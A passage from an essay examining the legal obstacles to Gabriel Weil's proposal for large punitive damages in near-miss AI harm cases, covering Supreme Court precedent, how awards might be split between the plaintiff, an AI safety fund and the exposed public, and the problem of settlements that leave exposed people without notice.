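American law is another obstacle. Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, but Weil wants them available without either. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional. If the injured person's own loss is $10 million, Weil's award is 8,100 times as large. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the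 case.

That ruling also raises the moral question of why the injured person should collect money based on the danger to everyone. Her share of the $81 billion is about $10, the same as anyone else's. The other eight billion people, including the girl in Azerbaijan, were in the same danger.

Punitive damages deter the company no matter who receives them. The best argument for giving the plaintiff some of the money is that her lawsuit exposed the danger, which benefits everyone. But even 1% of the award would be $810 million, far more than anyone needs as an incentive to sue. Several American states already take a share of punitive damages for public funds, and Weil suggests that legislation could direct part of the damages he proposes to an AI safety fund. Another part could go to the people exposed to the risk, though $10 each would hardly cover the cost of sending it. If developers had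 already paid into a fund for the same risk, the court should subtract that payment from the award.

Limiting how much of the award the plaintiff keeps gives her a reason to settle, and most lawsuits already end in a settlement. Suppose she may keep only $100 million of the $81 billion. The company can offer her $200 million to drop the case. She gets twice as much, the company saves more than $80 billion, and the other people exposed to the danger get nothing and may never hear about it. To prevent this, a court would have to approve settlements in near-miss cases, and someone representing the exposed people would need the right to object.
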